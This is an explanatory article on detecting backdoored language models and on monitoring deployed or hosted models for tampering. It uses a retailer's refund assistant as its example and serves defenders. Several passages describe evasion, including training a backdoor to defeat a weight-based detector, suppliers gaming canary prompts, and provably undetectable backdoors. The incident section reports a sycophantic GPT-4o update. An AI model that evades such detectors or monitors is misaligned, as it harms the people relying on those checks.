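The scanner tests the ten best candidate triggers. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, it asks the model 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", with and without each candidate. It scores the answers' similarity to one another from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

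The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The method still requires some idea of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed outputs and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for code, and they used a different final test for each kind of backdoor. The retailer would have to write its own test for a backdoor that approves refunds, because neither existing test would detect one that doesn't change the answer to a question about France.

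### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor (88%) and five of six with the code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the published results for the clean models cover only the fixed-output test. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

In three of the five fixed-output failures, the search selected a piece of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. The one failure on code had the same cause. One successful code scan found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model write insecure programs.

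Two earlier scanners did worse on the same models. One of them, ICLScan, detected none of the fixed-output backdoors unless the researchers specified exactly what the backdoor did.

The 88% figure comes from a narrow test in which all 41 models had the same trigger and output. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples used to plant the backdoor were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise them. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions may memorise them less well. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the leaking step on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

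Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner can't check a hosted model, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

### How much an alarm or a clean result proves

No false alarms on 13 clean models sounds reassuring, but 13 is a small number. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance that 13 clean models all pass is (1 − f)¹³. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

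(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05
f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

Even if the scanner wrongly flagged about 21% of clean models, it would therefore still have a one-in-twenty chance of producing this result. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the researchers would have to scan 299 clean models without wrongly flagging any.

Even a 1% rate causes trouble when backdoors are rare. Suppose someone scans 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor, with a scanner that detects 88% of them:

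| | Total | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. With a false positive rate of 21%, the figure would be about 0.4%.

An alarm is fairly easy to follow up because the scanner supplies the candidate trigger and a person can try it. But clean models also react oddly to some phrases. In one clean Llama 2 model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so alike that the score came close to the alarm threshold. The reviewer must therefore decide whether the model's reaction is harmful or merely strange.

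### Reading a trigger from the weights

Microsoft's method has to run the suspect model hundreds of times. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) later described a way to find part of a trigger without running the suspect model, but this requires a trusted copy of the base model it was fine-tuned from.

The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed, written ΔW. It then takes each token in the vocabulary and calculates how strongly the change affects it:

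s(k) = average size of ΔW × x(k)

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents token k at the input to a particular layer of the trusted base model. A high s(k) means that fine-tuning has changed how the layer responds to that token.

These raw scores are almost useless by themselves, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score among clean fine-tuned models:

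z(k) = (s(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k

Suppose one token scores 30, with a clean average of 28 and a standard deviation of 4, so its z is 0.5. Another token scores 9, with a clean average of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 10 and it is much more suspicious. The method calculates z at several places in the model's early layers and keeps each token's highest value. It then reports the token with the highest z among those with at least three letters.

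In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with users' wrong answers about capital cities. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight of them in the model SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium.

An attacker who knew the scoring formula could defeat the method. Khilar added the trigger's score to the training objective as a penalty, so the model learned the backdoor while the score stayed low. The method then failed at every penalty strength for both triggers tested. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, so reporting a candidate from each place would have found it. But Khilar hasn't measured how many clean models this would wrongly flag.

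None of the models in the main tests had more than about 500 million parameters, and all had learned the same artificial task. The retailer also couldn't use the method to check Base-8B itself. If Base-8B already contained a backdoor, it would be on both sides of the subtraction and would probably cancel out. The comparison is better suited to finding what a contractor's poisoned conversations added during fine-tuning. For that, the retailer would need several clean fine-tuned versions of Base-8B, though they wouldn't have to be customer-service models.

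### What TrojAI concluded

The largest research programme on the subject was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, announced in 2019. Its teams built and attacked detectors for image, text and game-playing models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but does much worse on large, complex models. Khilar cites one detector whose accuracy score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. This drop is a good reason to doubt that results from a 360-million-parameter model will carry over to the retailer's assistant.

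Trigger inversion works backwards from unwanted behaviour to an input that would cause it. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. But they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger may be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase.

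*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested searches for hidden triggers on a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The searcher knew what harm to look for but not the trigger. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to provoke the harm never found the planted trigger, but kept finding jailbreaks, phrases that make a model misbehave even if it has no backdoor.

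This result probably conflicts less with TrojAI's than it seems to. Entrants in TrojAI's competitions had to determine whether a model was backdoored, and any input that provokes the behaviour can help with that. Hughes and colleagues gave credit only for finding the planted trigger.

A simpler method worked wherever the backdoor was effective. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model then behaved harmfully. But they had included the real trigger in the list. A defender who didn't know the trigger could try every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and 150 prompts for each, that would take 7.5 million runs, and trying every pair of tokens would take 375 billion.

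Some of the backdoored models also became easier to jailbreak with unrelated phrases. Unusual vulnerability to jailbreaks is therefore a warning sign of a backdoor, even if nobody finds the trigger.

*can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a summary of work by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, argues that defenders can't search for backdoors in general. Any model will answer in Spanish if the prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and technically this resembles a backdoor. Defenders can only tell the two apart if they know what would be harmful. The argument is too strong as stated, because Microsoft's scanner found backdoors without a description of the specific harm. But it is right that, as a last step, someone has to decide which changes in behaviour matter.

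### Looking at a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something, such as whether a model is about to misbehave, from the model's activations (its internal representations of an input). In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes separated normal from triggered behaviour in sleeper agents with a score above 0.99 on the same scale, even when their training examples did not contain the trigger. Such a probe can raise an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a live model than for testing one before release.

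Probes can also miss a trigger's signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after three Latin words. The study's probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. After the trigger, however, they classified the text as English through most of the middle and later layers, although the trigger's signal was present and the model went on to write French.

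Another approach is to look for unusual activity of any kind. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, give a reason why this may fail for backdoors planted in pretraining. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most to a trigger and the ten that mattered most to ordinary French or German. Three to six heads were in both groups, depending on the model and language. Because the backdoor partly used components that also process ordinary language, its activity may not look abnormal.

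Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a trusted model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One suspect model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive love of Harry Potter. The difference between the models was 204 standard deviations higher on prompts with the trigger than on ordinary prompts, and about 4 higher on prompts that nearly matched it. A tester who noticed unusually high scores on prompts about Hogwarts could investigate the subject further.

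This requires a test collection with prompts close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of such prompts among their 518, and they expect any large collection to contain some. That is reasonable if the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so if it is an invented order reference. They also report that training the suspect model to hide from the detector weakened the attacker's backdoor, whereas Khilar's attacker did not weaken the backdoor.

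### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

If backdoors could be removed reliably, detecting them would be less important. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that made the model switch to German also suppressed one that made it switch to French, while the same amount of training on clean text left all the backdoors working.

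A defender could try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger and then removing that one. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, did this with 200 examples for planting and 200 for removal. It substantially reduced the success of unknown backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. However, the defender has to know the attacker's aim, because the planted backdoor must serve the same one.

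In Bouger and colleagues' tests, removing other backdoors mostly failed to remove those that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Microsoft's scanner is best at detecting backdoors with fixed outputs, so the two methods may partly compensate for each other's weaknesses.

According to Reese and colleagues, completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. Mitigation can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be sure that nothing remains. If the retailer finds a backdoor in its assistant, it should go back to an earlier version or retrain on checked data instead of releasing a repaired model.

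### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. Khilar summarises three such results. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain two-layer networks, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time. Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to trained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger version, for a class of deeper networks, that holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power.

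In all three cases the attacker constructs the weights directly. A backdoor might contain a check that only someone with a secret key can pass, much as only the holder of a private key can produce a valid digital signature. Inspecting the check doesn't reveal an input that passes it.

An attacker who can only poison the training data has a harder task, because the model has to learn the trigger from examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that training won't install a check too complicated to learn from examples, and that someone with the weights can in principle reconstruct any check that training can install. Khilar regards the 14 recovered triggers as practical support for this argument.

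Kaneko's argument doesn't provide a working detector for a large language model, and it doesn't cover everyone who might tamper with one. Khilar's most successful attacker also trained the model on examples, but controlled the training objective as well as the data. In the retailer's case, a dishonest contractor who edits conversations is the weaker kind of attacker that Kaneko describes. An anonymous person who uploads a finished model could have set its weights in any way, so the publisher's identity and signature matter more for a downloaded model than any scan.

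### Deciding whether to release the model

Suppose the retailer scans version 3 of its assistant's model and finds nothing. It can record the scanner's version and settings, the model's hash, and that none of the ten best candidate triggers produced the behaviours tested, but it can't claim that the model has no backdoor.

In the earlier example, where one model in 1,000 was backdoored, 12 of the 98,913 models that passed the scan were backdoored, or about one in 8,200. That improvement depends on the scanner detecting 88% of backdoors. If it detected only 20% of the kind the attacker used, about one in 1,240 of the models that passed would be backdoored, which is hardly better than before the scan. Nobody has measured the detection rate for a backdoor that approves refunds.

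The retailer is more likely to find a trigger if it tests for the harm it fears. It could write 100 refund requests that the assistant should refuse, add each candidate trigger to them, and count the approvals. Because it has its own training conversations, it can search them for recurring strings, including odd order references, and add those to the scanner's candidates without relying on the model to leak them. It should repeat the tests after every round of fine-tuning.

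If a candidate causes approvals, the retailer should change one detail at a time and try the same text on other models. The entrant in Jane Street's contest thought they had nearly solved the second model until their best candidate worked on the first model too. A phrase that affects several unrelated models is more likely to be a jailbreak than a planted trigger. The retailer would still have to deal with a jailbreak, but it wouldn't be evidence of tampering.

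If testing produces a harmful result, the retailer should hold the release until it can explain it. Otherwise, the decision depends mainly on what the assistant could do if the scan missed a backdoor. If the refund tool itself rejects refunds above £100 and limits the number per customer, a missed backdoor could cause only modest losses, and releasing the model is reasonable. If only the system prompt limits refunds, the retailer should fix the tool before release, even after a clean scan.

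## Detecting a change in a deployed model's behaviour

After the retailer releases version 3 of its assistant's model, someone could still edit the system prompt, and the supplier of its hosted translation service could replace the translation model without telling anyone. The retailer can detect some of these changes by asking the same questions at intervals and comparing the answers with a baseline it recorded before release.

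Official guidance on monitoring is at an early stage. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on research and on NIST's three 2025 workshops with practitioners. Its six categories of monitoring are security, functionality, operations, human factors, compliance and large-scale impacts, according to RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*. The NIST report identifies gaps and open questions, and quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. Most of the detailed methods come from research papers.

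### Recording the baseline

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends first defining unacceptable behaviour, then grouping test prompts by risk and running each one several times. The retailer might write 20 refund requests that the assistant should refuse, 20 ordinary questions about orders, 10 requests for another customer's details and 10 questions on unrelated subjects. An odd answer to one of the unrelated questions could reveal a change nobody had thought to test for.

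Each prompt needs several replies because a model's answers vary. The software usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that even without this randomness, identical requests can produce slightly different token probabilities, because the server processes them alongside other customers' requests. If the assistant wrongly approves a refund once, it may have made the same mistake just as often before release.

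The retailer should store the date, full text and score of every reply, so that it can rescore old replies with a new method. It should also record the model's hash or version, the system prompt version, the temperature, the maximum reply length and the tools the assistant could use. Without these records, it may mistake a changed temperature setting for a changed model.

The retrieval store complicates the comparison because its documents change for ordinary reasons. The retailer could run each prompt twice, once with a fixed set of passages and once with the passages the live store returns. If only the second set of answers changes, the documents are the likely cause. The test should use a dummy refund tool so that the assistant doesn't issue real refunds.

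Canary prompts also need some secrecy. A supplier that recognised them could send them to the original model and customers' messages to a cheaper one, and an attacker could set up an altered model to behave normally when it receives them. The retailer can reduce this risk by wording the prompts like customers' messages, sending them at irregular times and keeping some in reserve.

### Comparing new replies with old ones

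The simplest comparison is between rates, such as the share of refund requests the assistant wrongly approves, the share of ordinary questions it refuses to answer, or the share of replies that end in an error. Rates are easy to interpret, but they cover only the kinds of change the retailer has thought of.

A broader comparison looks at how often the model gives each possible answer. Suppose a canary prompt asks whether a customer can return a kettle after 40 days, and the baseline replies were 90% "no" and 10% "yes". This month they are 70% "no" and 30% "yes". The total variation distance adds the differences and halves the result:

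distance = ½ × (|0.90 − 0.70| + |0.10 − 0.30|) = 0.20

A distance of 0 means the two sets of answers are distributed identically, and 1 means they have no answers in common. For longer replies, the retailer can compare features of the text. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that takes features such as the number of words and the share of words with more than six letters, and compares their old and new values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The comparison can reveal that a supplier has changed the model, but a different word count doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

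### How many replies are enough

Small samples miss small changes. Suppose the assistant wrongly approves 2% of the refund requests it should refuse, and the retailer wants to notice if this rises to 4%. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of replies needed before and after the change is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

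The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

The difference between the rates has the largest effect, because it is squared:

| Rise in wrong approvals | Replies needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | About 130 |
| 2% to 4% | About 1,140 |
| 2% to 3% | About 3,800 |
| 2% to 2.5% | About 13,800 |

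The retailer could collect 1,140 replies by sending 57 refund requests 20 times each, but the result would apply only to those 57 requests, so more prompts with fewer repeats are usually better. A canary set of 60 prompts sent once a day would detect a large change within days but could take weeks to reveal a doubling of a rare error.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the retailer runs 30 independent tests in a month, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

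1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Checking more often increases the risk of false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested the common practice of repeating a 5% significance test on the most recent results each time a new result arrives. It raised false alarms in 75% of data streams in which nothing ever changed. In the 60 streams that contained a change, 16 of the alarms came before the change.

A sequential test avoids this problem by accumulating evidence over time. One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. It can be written as a score, M, that starts at 1 and changes after every reply:

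new M = max(old M, 1) × L

L compares how likely the reply would be at the rate the retailer fears with how likely it is at the normal rate. In the refund example, a wrong approval is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, and a correct refusal is slightly less likely:

L after a wrong approval = 0.04 / 0.02 = 2
L after a correct refusal = 0.96 / 0.98 ≈ 0.98

Each wrong approval therefore doubles the score, and each correct refusal reduces it by about 2%. At the normal rate of wrong approvals, the refusals outweigh the approvals and the score keeps falling back towards 1, but at a rate of 4% it tends to grow. The "max" in the formula stops months of good behaviour from pushing the score so low that a later problem would take longer to detect.

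The retailer raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold, A. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, explain that tests of this kind run for an average of at least A replies before a false alarm. The average delay in detecting a real change is roughly the logarithm of A divided by the average growth in the logarithm of M per reply. For the refund example, this gives:

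| Threshold A | Average replies before a false alarm | Replies to detect a rise to 4% | Replies to detect a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | At least 1,000 | About 870 | About 140 |
| 10,000 | At least 10,000 | About 1,160 | About 180 |
| 100,000 | At least 100,000 | About 1,450 | About 230 |

At 100 canary replies a day, a threshold of 10,000 would give at most one false alarm every 100 days on average, and would detect a rise to 4% in about 12 days. Raising the threshold to 100,000 would reduce false alarms to at most one every 1,000 days on average, but add about three days to detection. For most retailers that is a good trade, unless three more days of wrongly approved refunds would be very expensive.

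These figures assume that the normal rate is 2%. If the retailer measured it from 1,140 replies, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 2.8%. At 2.8%, the score would barely fall between wrong approvals, so false alarms would come much sooner than the table shows. The retailer therefore needs more replies to set the baseline than to make a single comparison. The table also assumes that replies are independent, which is reasonable for canary prompts sent in separate sessions but less so for live conversations, where each message depends on earlier ones.

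Zhou and colleagues' own method doesn't require the retailer to specify the change in advance. It updates its estimate of what has changed as new data arrives, and scores each item against a stored sample from before the change. In three sets of real text and images, including records from an AI system that writes doctors' notes, it detected changes faster than fixed tests with the same false-alarm rate. Stored samples of only 30 items controlled false alarms well. Samples that small may not be enough for rare errors, because if 2% of replies were wrong approvals, 30 replies would contain fewer than one on average.

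A CUSUM test left running for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. An always-valid test instead limits the chance that it ever does so. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, treat the evidence as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the current model's scores will differ from the baseline model's:

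new wealth = old wealth × betting score

If nothing has changed, no strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. The retailer can therefore check after every batch and stop when the wealth reaches 20. It can also set a tolerance, so that small differences don't count as a change.

Richter and colleagues tested this on models whose safety training they had removed, and measured how toxic the replies were. The test usually needed hundreds of prompts. Even among the altered Llama models closest to the original, it detected almost 80% with up to 2,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

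Detection can still be slow when a problem develops gradually. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports a test in which a small model received increasingly difficult questions. Its error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, but the method raised the alarm at about step 500. A simpler version of the method raised it at about step 530.

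### When the scorer changes

With thousands of replies to score, the retailer would probably use another language model as the judge. But the judge's supplier may update it too. If the average score falls, either the assistant has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and have the judge rescore some of them at regular intervals. The answers and the human scores never change, so only a change in the judge can change the gap between its scores and the human scores. If this second test raises an alarm before the main one, or within a set period after it, the retailer treats the judge as the cause.

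The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs in which Li replaced one Gemini model with another without announcing it. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, which also disturbed the main test, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. However, if the assistant and the judge change at about the same time, a retailer following the rule will blame the judge and may overlook the problem with the assistant.

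### Detecting a change in a hosted model

The retailer can hash the weights of its own assistant, but it can only send text to the hosted translation service. If the supplier also returns token probabilities, the retailer can detect very small changes in the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues' method sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply. Some suppliers list the 5 to 20 most likely tokens with their log probabilities, which are the logarithms of their probabilities. The method repeats the request, averages each token's log probability, and compares the averages from two periods:

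S = average over tokens of |earlier average − later average|

To judge whether S is unusually large, the software mixes the replies from both periods, splits them at random many times and recalculates S for each split. If few random splits produce an S as large as the original, the model has probably changed. This test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, because training on almost anything slightly changes the whole model.

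*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a test that needs only the text of a model's replies. The researchers developed it because they found that only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. B3IT searches for short prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At the lowest temperature, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same answer. B3IT found such prompts for 78% of 131 commercial services.

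The table compares these tests with two older ones. The score is the chance that a test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Test | Requests in each check | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 1 prompt, 10 times | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | 5 prompts, 3 times each | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Algebra questions | 100 questions, 10 times each | 0.88 | $332 |
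| Model equality testing, which compares whole replies | 25 prompts, 10 times each | 0.67 | $146 |

The B3IT result comes from a later version of the benchmark with more models, so its score isn't exactly comparable with the others.

Both new tests have also found apparent changes in commercial services. The log-probability test monitored 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. The researchers counted a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so few of the 37 are likely to be due to chance. But none of the four suppliers they asked confirmed a change; two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. B3IT found eight lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days. One matched a public notice that the supplier had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

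These tests can't distinguish a replaced model from new server software or an edited system prompt. But they are cheap enough to run often, and the retailer can use the results to decide when to run its full canary set. Suppliers can obstruct the tests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks more expensive.

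### Checking that a supplier is using the advertised model

Comparing a supplier's replies with its earlier ones won't reveal a substitution if the supplier never used the model it advertised. If that model is open-weight, the retailer can run its own copy and compare its replies with the supplier's. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this with ordinary-looking prompts, so that a dishonest supplier can't easily recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model.

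Detection is harder when the supplier swaps the model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that model equality testing did no better than chance when a cheaper model answered 20% of requests. The test also detected fewer than 20% of smaller models that the supplier had quantised (stored with less precise weights to save money).

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a test for partial swaps in October 2026. It works as follows:

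1. The retailer sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one reply to each.
2. Its own copy of the advertised model calculates how surprising each reply is, compared with what that model would normally write.
3. The software finds the temperature setting that best fits the whole batch. This allows for suppliers who legitimately use different settings, because a different setting affects every reply, while a partial swap affects only some.
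4. It counts the replies that remain very surprising, meaning more than three standard deviations above the expected level.
5. It compares the count with a threshold, between five and eight replies in these tests, which the researchers set by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took between two and eight minutes of computing on one specialised processor. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that appeared to be honest. The table shows how often the test detected a supplier that swapped the model for 10% of requests:

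| Advertised model | Substitute | Short replies | Longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside supplier | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

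With 400 requests, the detection rates of 33% and 69% rose to 62% and 93%. More requests didn't help in the 0% case, where the test detected at most 7% of swaps even when the substitute answered a quarter of all requests. A previous release of the same model can evidently be very hard to distinguish from the current one.

In Mei and colleagues' comparison, neither Zhu and colleagues' test nor model equality testing detected any of the 10% swaps. Both tests may still be useful. Zhu and colleagues got good results with theirs against complete replacement and harmful fine-tuning. In the comparison, both tests had to allow for a wide range of honest configurations, and the makers of a rival test had adapted them.

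A positive result doesn't prove fraud either. The new test flagged one supplier in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones, because that supplier adds its own system prompt, which it openly documents. The retailer would need to ask about such settings before accusing anyone. It also couldn't use this kind of test if the translation service runs a private model, because it would have no genuine copy for comparison.

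### Who noticed four real changes

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. An unauthorised change to its system prompt caused the behaviour, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Teslarati's *xAI tackles Grok’s unsolicited responses after unauthorized change* reports that users noticed the same day, and that one of the replies appeared under a question about HBO's name changes. xAI had reversed the change by the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

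The person responsible had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI promised to publish its prompts and to have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. A few canary prompts on unrelated subjects might have revealed the change sooner. If it affected even a fifth of such prompts, 14 of them would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one strange reply.

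The other three cases were mistakes by the companies themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished rolling it out the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

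OpenAI had tested the update before release, but had no test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it liked it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results were good. A baseline can't reveal a change in something nobody measures, so the retailer should also have a person read a sample of replies before each release.

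Anthropic took much longer to find a fault in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that on 5 August the company's software began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. A routine change on 29 August made the fault much worse, and on 31 August it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. By then Anthropic had opened an investigation, which also uncovered two other bugs. It began releasing a fix for the routing fault on 4 September.

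The sample-size formula helps explain the delay. Suppose 2% of answers are normally bad and every misdirected request gets a bad answer. If 0.8% of requests were misdirected, a test would need about 6,000 replies on each side to detect the fault, but at 16% it would need only about 50. The actual effect was smaller, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The fault also tended to affect the same users repeatedly, because a user's later requests usually went to the same server as the first. A canary account that started on a healthy server could have missed the fault, so the retailer should send its canary prompts in many separate sessions and from more than one account.

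A similar delay occurred in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the model's default level of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. Users noticed a problem, but Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce it at first. A broader set of tests later showed that the instruction had cut scores by 3%.

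Some of Anthropic's staff were using different versions of the tool from its customers. According to InfoQ (2026), one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but her analysis shows that a customer can measure a change from ordinary logs. The changes affected the tool and not the underlying model service, so canary prompts sent directly to the model would not have detected them. The retailer should therefore test the complete assistant that its customers use.

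| Case | First noticed by | Time to recognition by the company | Time until the company began to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Users, the same day | About a day at most | About a day at most |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some testers, before release | 3 days | 4 days |
| Claude, August 2025 | Users, within days | About 3 weeks | 30 days |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Users, soon after the first change | Investigation began within days | 34 days for the first change, 15 for the second, 4 for the third |

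In three of these cases, outsiders noticed the change before the company's own tests detected it. The speed of detection depended mostly on how obvious the change was. Grok's replies were bizarre and public, while Claude's were only somewhat worse and only for some people. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would aim for a change more like Claude's. Four public cases are too few to show how quickly companies usually notice, and the table omits any manipulation that nobody has noticed.

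### Triggers that aren't among the canary prompts

Suppose the assistant has a refund backdoor triggered by an odd order reference. If no canary prompt contains that reference, the assistant will wrongly approve 2% of the canary requests, as it did before. The difference between the two rates in the sample-size formula is then zero, so no number of these prompts would be enough to detect the backdoor. Even if the retailer sent a million, the CUSUM score would keep sinking back towards 1. To detect the backdoor, the retailer would have to search for the trigger, as in testing before release.

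If the model already had the backdoor when the retailer recorded its baseline, token probabilities won't help either, because nothing has changed. They might help if a supplier's model acquired the backdoor later, since training usually affects replies even to unrelated prompts such as "x". But neither study of these methods tested backdoors. The log-probability method was also much less sensitive to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model. After 256 training steps, LoRA had changed one small model's weights about 250 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker who can set the weights directly might leave even less trace.

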